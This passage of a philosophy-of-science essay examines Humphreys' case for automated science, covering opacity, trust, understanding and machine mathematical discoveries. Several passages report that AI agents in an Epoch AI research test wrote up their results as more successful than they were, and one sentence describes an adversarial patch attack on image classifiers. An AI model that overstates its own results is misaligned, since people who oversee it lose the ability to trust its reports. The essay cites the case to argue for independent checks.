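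In an example from mathematics, researchers suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time on knots that were not in its training data, which suggested that the link existed, and three of the measurements contributed most to its accuracy. The team used these three to form a conjecture, revised it after finding exceptions, and proved the revised version. The proof does not use the network, so it would be valid even if the network's predictions had been wrong.

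Krenn and Champion report a harder case. Krenn and two physicists used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, and it produced more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than existing ones. The physicists can confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't see why the designs worked. So a good check can show that a result is correct without showing why.

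Duede accepts that opacity matters again when scientists treat the output itself as a claim about the world. They then need a reason to think the model is reliable, and if they can't check the particular output, they have to rely on indirect evidence. Durán and Formanek, whose account Koskinen discusses, list several kinds: verification and validation, tests of whether the result survives changes to the model, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. All of these are useful, but success on familiar cases is weak evidence about an unfamiliar one, and a discovery would be most valuable in unfamiliar cases.

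One fallback is to read the machine's own account of its work, but that account may be unreliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. The best result, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

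The evaluators could see this without interpreting any weights because they could measure the gain and compare it with a known human result. Someone who read only the write-ups would have overrated the methods. The capability figures will soon be out of date, and two newer models that already had information about the human method did better, though they didn't fully solve the task. The need for a check that doesn't depend on the machine's own report will probably last longer.

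Ordinary research has no set of known answers to check results against, though a careful laboratory can still repeat the experiments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that in many evaluations, agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but these tasks are a narrow part of what researchers do. It is much harder to measure whether a question was worth asking or an explanation is illuminating. Caution matters most for work that is hard to measure, because people have to rely more on their own judgement, and Humphreys worries that they may lose the means to exercise it.

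### Who answers for the result?

Koskinen's worry would remain even if the machine were reliable. She distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, but a scientist who invents data betrays the colleagues who trusted them. Modern science depends on this moral kind of trust because members of large teams can't check all of each other's work.

According to Koskinen, philosophers who hold this view can easily accommodate ordinary instruments. A biologist may not know how a microscope works, but somebody does, and the biologist trusts that person to have built it properly. When an instrument is essentially opaque to everyone, including its developers, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for it. This challenges the first premise of Humphreys' argument, because although science has long used instruments that outdo people, somebody usually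 understood them.

She considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together count as one extended knower, with the scientist answering for both. People's own memories, after all, are opaque to them too. She replies that scientists do not normally accept a hunch from an opaque mind as justification. They ask for reasons that others can examine, and an opaque system may not provide any.

Koskinen agrees with Duede that this is no problem when the system only suggests hypotheses. Even for justification, she may be asking for too much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and the people who run a drug trial can answer for the trial without knowing how the drug works. A scientist can also take responsibility for how they tested a network, what they left out and where they would not use it, but that is less than full responsibility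 for everything the network does. Brown and colleagues designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it a toaster. The difference in responsibility matters because, before that attack, a conscientious tester could have wrongly vouched for such a classifier.

### Aims of science that do not mention people

Humphreys' second premise is that human understanding doesn't set the limits of scientific knowledge. Krenn and Champion go further and ask whether understanding itself has to be human. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform science, but scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions, so prediction cannot be the only aim of science.

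Krenn and Champion take their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists can understand a phenomenon, by this definition, if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculations. De Regt and Dieks call such a theory intelligible. A physicist meets this standard if she knows that heating a sealed can of gas will raise the pressure, without computing by how much. Krenn and Champion point out that the definition doesn't require a human mind, so a machine could in principle meet it too. They admit that "without exact calculations" is difficult to apply to an algorithm, and they are still looking for a version that a computer could measure.

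If they find one, Humphreys' automated scenario could include understanding as well as accurate prediction, and the case for welcoming it would be stronger. People could still lack that understanding, so Krenn and Champion propose that researchers build a "Teacher AI" to explain machine discoveries to them using diagrams, simpler examples and exercises. They note that people learn from each other by talking, without inspecting each other's neurons. Their proposal directly answers the worry about translation, since the machine would do the translating.

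A teacher of this kind would be worth having, but its lessons would also be machine outputs, and a student who can't follow the original discovery may be unable to tell a faithful simplification from a misleading one. The overstated write-ups in the Epoch AI experiment show this is a practical concern. The exercises could help if they had the student predict the results of new experiments, because the student could then check the predictions against what happened.

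## How does the argument stand against the volume's more sceptical chapters?

Several of the chapters that follow Humphreys' in the volume argue that science needs people more than he suggests. Bertolaso and Sterpetti mention no reply by Humphreys to the other contributors, so the replies given here on his behalf are reconstructed from his published position. His distinction between the hybrid and automated scenarios matters for nearly all of these replies, because an objection can show that people who work with machines still need to understand things, but not show that machines could never do science alone.

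### Prediction without understanding

Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, responds to Chris Anderson, who claimed in *Wired* in 2008 that huge amounts of data were making the scientific method obsolete. If Boyle and Gay-Lussac had fed their measurements of gases to a learning machine, it would have found a function for predicting new measurements, and science might have gone without the gas laws, the gas constant and the idea of colliding molecules.

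Boon argues that strict empiricists have no good answer to Anderson. If a theory's only value is its fit with the data, a machine-made function that fits better is the better product, even if nobody understands it. She thinks this leaves out that scientists also use theories to ask relevant questions, interpret unfamiliar problems, spot analogies and design interventions, which require knowledge they can comprehend. She accepts that machine learning is useful for prediction, classification and pattern recognition.

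Even the data depend on such knowledge. A physicist who reports that lead melts at 327.5 ± 0.1°C started with scattered thermometer readings. To get a melting point from them, the physicist needs the concept of temperature, the expectation that a substance always melts at about the same temperature, and enough knowledge of the equipment to attribute the scatter to it rather than to the lead.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), gives a more exact account of what is missing. He asks when people who learn from an ordinary deep network that something is the case also understand why it is. Drawing on several theories of understanding, he sets five conditions:

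- There is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the fact, contains nothing irrelevant and meets some further requirement, such as citing a law or a cause.
- The explanation is true, or at least fits the most important data.
- The person accepts it.
- The person can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.
- The person is justified in accepting it.

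One of his examples is a set of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast four weather variables across the globe. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although the researchers used almost no meteorology. Suppose such a network correctly forecasts a hot day in Rome. Its calculations may contain an explanation, such as warm air arriving from the Sahara, but a meteorologist typically can't tell, and so can't accept the explanation or reason with it. The network's record is a reason to believe the forecast, but not any particular explanation of the heat.

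Beisbart adds that scientists can still use networks to find information that helps them explain things, as long as they investigate further themselves. The mathematicians who used a network to find a conjecture about knots did something similar.

Humphreys could accept almost all of this. His argument is about the growth of knowledge, and a meteorologist can know that tomorrow will be hot without understanding why. He also didn't need Anderson's claim that theories are obsolete. But Boon has the stronger case about the hybrid scenario. A doctor whose patient fits none of the usual patterns has to reason about causes, and reliable predictions for typical patients won't help much.

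She has less to say against the automated scenario. She leaves open whether machines could in principle produce knowledge that people can use. If they can't, she says, a future without science would require machines to take over every epistemic task, which she thinks unlikely. That is a forecast about machines, and some of the tasks she had in mind no longer look safe from automation. She says designing experimental set-ups requires human knowledge, but Krenn's programs have designed experiments that no physicist had been able to find.

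### Can a machine make a discovery?

Sterpetti, one of the volume's editors, attacks the automated scenario directly in *Mathematical Proofs and Scientific Discovery*. He argues that people who expect machines to make discoveries wrongly picture mathematicians as starting from axioms and deducing theorems. Following the philosopher Carlo Cellucci, he thinks mathematicians start from a problem and look for a hypothesis that would solve it. They then deduce consequences from the hypothesis, check that these don't contradict each other, and compare them with what they already know. On this view, a hypothesis is plausible if the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons against it.

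Sterpetti grants that machines can, in a sense, do deduction. A computer can keep applying the rules of logic to the axioms and the results, and it will eventually derive any theorem that follows. But no such procedure exists for hypotheses, because the evidence doesn't settle which one to draw. The emeralds examined so far fit both "all emeralds are green" and "the emeralds examined so far are green and the rest will be blue", so somebody has to judge which is more plausible.

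He denies that this judgement is a calculation of probability. He takes a probability to be the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, but often nobody knows how many rival hypotheses are possible. He concludes that computers can't assess plausibility and therefore can't make discoveries.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because Sterpetti shows at most that no procedure is guaranteed to pick the right hypothesis. Human scientists have no such procedure either, and a machine could also choose well most of the time without a guarantee and without counting possible cases. Chess programs can't search the game to its end, yet they rank moves well enough to beat every human player.

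There is now also direct evidence from mathematics. An operator T turns each vector in a space into another vector. A subspace is invariant if T never takes a vector out of it. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. One way to look for such a subspace is to pick a non-zero vector x and take the smallest closed subspace that contains

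x, Tx, T²x, T³x, …

This subspace is always invariant, so the search fails only if the subspace is the whole space. A counterexample must therefore be an operator whose subspace is the whole space for every choice of x.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

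Sterpetti might say that this is only deduction, which he already accepts that machines can do. But a machine can't find such a proof by listing every consequence of the axioms. If ten moves are possible at each step, there are 10^50 sequences of fifty steps. A machine that finds a long proof has to select the promising steps, and Sterpetti himself says there is no algorithm for selecting them.

In a footnote, he suggests two questions to ask about an alleged machine discovery. The first is whether the program produced the hypothesis itself or its background knowledge already contained it, or a recipe for it. This counterexample was new. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar operators on other spaces, but a human mathematician would have had the same precedents. The second question is whether the program formed new concepts or only searched a well-defined space of possibilities. His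 model of a real advance is Cantor's work on infinite numbers, which needed concepts that traditional mathematics lacked. A counterexample to an old question is not obviously that kind of advance, but it is still a discovery, and his argument was meant to rule out every discovery by computation alone.

People also chose the question, as they did for a much larger set of results that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026. Its unreleased model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. These results are evidence of an ability to find proofs, but not of the separate ability to decide which problems are worth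 solving. Sterpetti quotes a 2002 claim that programs could already invent concepts and make conjectures. It is harder to produce ones that mathematicians would want to pursue.

*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* argues that finding proofs for recognised open questions will probably remain difficult for automated systems. The October results partly fit this, since they cover fewer than one in ten of the problems. But Sterpetti's argument works only if the task is impossible for machines, not just difficult.

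Computer-checked proofs suit Humphreys' position well. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a program checks every step against fixed rules, so people can know that a theorem is true without following the argument. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook points out that OpenAI posted a Lean version of its proof about the equations of fluid flow alongside the ordinary one, and that such versions were extremely tedious to write until very recently. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the October manuscripts came with checkable proof code. People have to check the remaining 400 or so in other ways, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Even with a Lean proof, someone must check that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

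### Judgement that nobody has written down

In *Phronesis and Automated Science*, a chapter in the same volume, Ratti adopts Humphreys' two scenarios, calls the hybrid one uncontroversial and argues that the automated one can't happen. He takes two terms from Aristotle. *Techne* is the skill of making something, such as a chair, by applying known rules. *Phronesis* is practical wisdom, the ability to recognise what matters in a particular situation and act well. Ratti thinks computer scientists treat science as if it needed only *techne*.

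His examples come from machine learning in biology. A program trained to find genes in human DNA will probably do less well on mouse DNA, but perhaps well enough for the purpose at hand. The researcher has to notice the difference, consider whether it has a biological meaning, and decide, without a fixed threshold, how much unreliability is acceptable. When a program sorts unlabelled data into groups, somebody also has to work out what the groups are in biological terms, which often takes collaboration between biologists and computer scientists.

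Ratti considers the objection that psychologists might one day turn such intuitions into rules for a computer. He replies that human intuitions depend on human biology, which computers lack, and that the only science anyone knows is a human activity.

But a learning machine doesn't need anyone to write down the rules. Ratti himself notices a resemblance between experts, who often can't explain their intuitions, and trained networks, which often produce results in ways that nobody can explain. If people acquire phronesis through experience, a system that learns from examples is a better candidate for it than a conventional program. The appeal to biology may show that a machine's judgement would differ from a person's, but it doesn't show that it would be worse. And if science is human by definition, Humphreys could use another name for what machines do.

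Ratti describes hybrid science well but doesn't rule out automated science. Whether today's machines have good scientific judgement is a separate question, and the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test are a reason not to assume they do.

Eric Winsberg's chapter on climate models is harder for Humphreys to answer. Winsberg is not hostile to Humphreys' wider project, and Schliesser recommends his discussion of Humphreys' importance for the philosophy of simulation. Engineers usually verify that a program solves a model's equations correctly, then validate the model by checking that it describes the world well enough. According to Bertolaso and Sterpetti, Winsberg argues that this procedure doesn't suit climate science. For complex non-linear systems, he thinks the best justification available is for modellers to explain to other modellers why an approximation was a rational choice for a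 particular problem. He concludes that science will probably remain human.

Global climate models, for example, divide the atmosphere into boxes usually much wider than a single cloud, so modellers replace the clouds with a formula for their average effect. Other modellers can ask them why they chose that formula and whether it would still hold in a warmer world.

This matters for Humphreys because people who can't interpret a network have to rely on testing it. They can test a weather network every day, but they can't test a projection for the year 2100 until then, and existing records come from a cooler climate. Modellers also can't explain the approximations a network formed during training to their peers in the way Winsberg describes. Winsberg therefore has the stronger case wherever people can't check the outcome in time.

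His conclusion that science will remain human needs the further assumption that only people can give and judge such explanations. Machines might do both in the automated scenario, but that possibility gives people today no reason to trust an opaque climate model.

### Processing signs and producing meaning

As Bertolaso and Sterpetti summarise it, Giuseppe Longo's objection is that researchers in artificial intelligence and biology use the word "information" for both the formal manipulation of signs and the production of meaning. Longo thinks that people who treat information as already present in the world confuse the two, and then overlook the human work of making sense of it. For example, a calculator divides 120 by 2 in the same way whether the answer is a speed or a price per person, and the user has to interpret the result.

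Humphreys already concedes part of Longo's point with his notion of representational opacity. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* also supports Longo, arguing that the usual techniques for making models interpretable are poorly suited to translating a model's output into scientific concepts.

The main disagreement is over whether a representation can be about something if nobody has interpreted it. Humphreys thought a network's representations might be about something even without an interpreter. Tree rings varied with rainfall long before anyone studied them, which seems to support his view, but Longo could reply that they were only wood until somebody treated them as a record.

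Longo is right that calculation alone doesn't produce meaning, but it doesn't follow that only people can. If a program that runs its own experiments treats a pressure reading as a temperature, its predictions will fail and it may have to correct the mistake. The reading then plays a role in how the program interacts with the world, which the calculator's 60 never did. Longo's distinction doesn't settle whether such a role amounts to meaning, which depends on what meaning is in general.

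### Treating the machine as an instrument

Mitchell, in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, takes a middle position. She accepts that learning machines can go beyond human cognition and that people may be unable to recover the rules the machines have learned. But she thinks people can decide whether to trust the machines by using the norms they already apply to scientific instruments. She defends these norms but does not claim that any particular system meets them.

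Her example is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), one of the main experimental methods for finding protein structures. Scientists put a protein solution in a strong magnetic field, which aligns the nuclei of its hydrogen atoms, then disturb the alignment with a radio pulse. As the nuclei realign, they emit radio signals, which nearby nuclei shift slightly. Scientists use these signals and the known amino acid sequence to infer the distances and angles between atoms, and from those the protein's shape.

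Nobody can look at the atoms directly to see whether the answer is right. Mitchell gives three grounds for trusting it:

- **Theory:** physicists have a theory of how the instrument works.
- **Replication:** the same procedure gives the same result at other times and places. In 1941, researchers reported a signal from the hydrogen in water but couldn't replicate it well enough. Two laboratories succeeded in 1946.
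- **Convergence:** different methods agree. In 1970, Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR on proteins in solution and X-rays on protein crystals could give similar structures.

She argues that the same grounds apply to machine learning. When researchers found in 2018 that they could not reproduce some published results in artificial intelligence, *Science* reported it as a crisis. She takes this as a sign that the field already accepts replication as a norm.

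Much of this fits Humphreys, whose argument in *Extending Ourselves* started from instruments. Mitchell also holds that every scientific model leaves something out and so offers only a partial perspective, and that a machine may offer a perspective no person could produce. Humphreys raised a similar possibility when he asked whether automated science has "distinctive styles of representation" (p. 13 of his chapter, quoted by Ratti).

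The comparison is weakest on theory. Physicists know why a neighbouring nucleus shifts the signal and what each measured quantity stands for. Mitchell suggests that researchers can study which learning rules suit which kinds of problem. This may explain why training tends to work, but it won't show what a trained network's hidden numbers stand for. Representational opacity therefore removes much of the first ground for trust, so people have to rely more on replication and convergence.

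Convergence with other methods is also weaker evidence when it comes from a network than when it comes from NMR. Mitchell trusts NMR as a test of rival protein structures partly because it responds to the behaviour of nuclei in general and is not tuned to any particular structure. AlphaFold2 learned from known protein structures, most of which came from X-ray crystallography, so it is less independent of X-ray crystallography than NMR is. Its agreement with a new X-ray structure is still strong evidence if the protein was not in the training data, but a bias in the older X-ray results could affect both the prediction and the new structure.

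Finally, an instrument has a user. Mitchell says that people influence all machine learning because they choose the data and the problem. This is true of hybrid science, where her norms add some of the practical caution that Humphreys' welcome needs. In the automated scenario, machines would make those choices too, and nobody would be using them as instruments.
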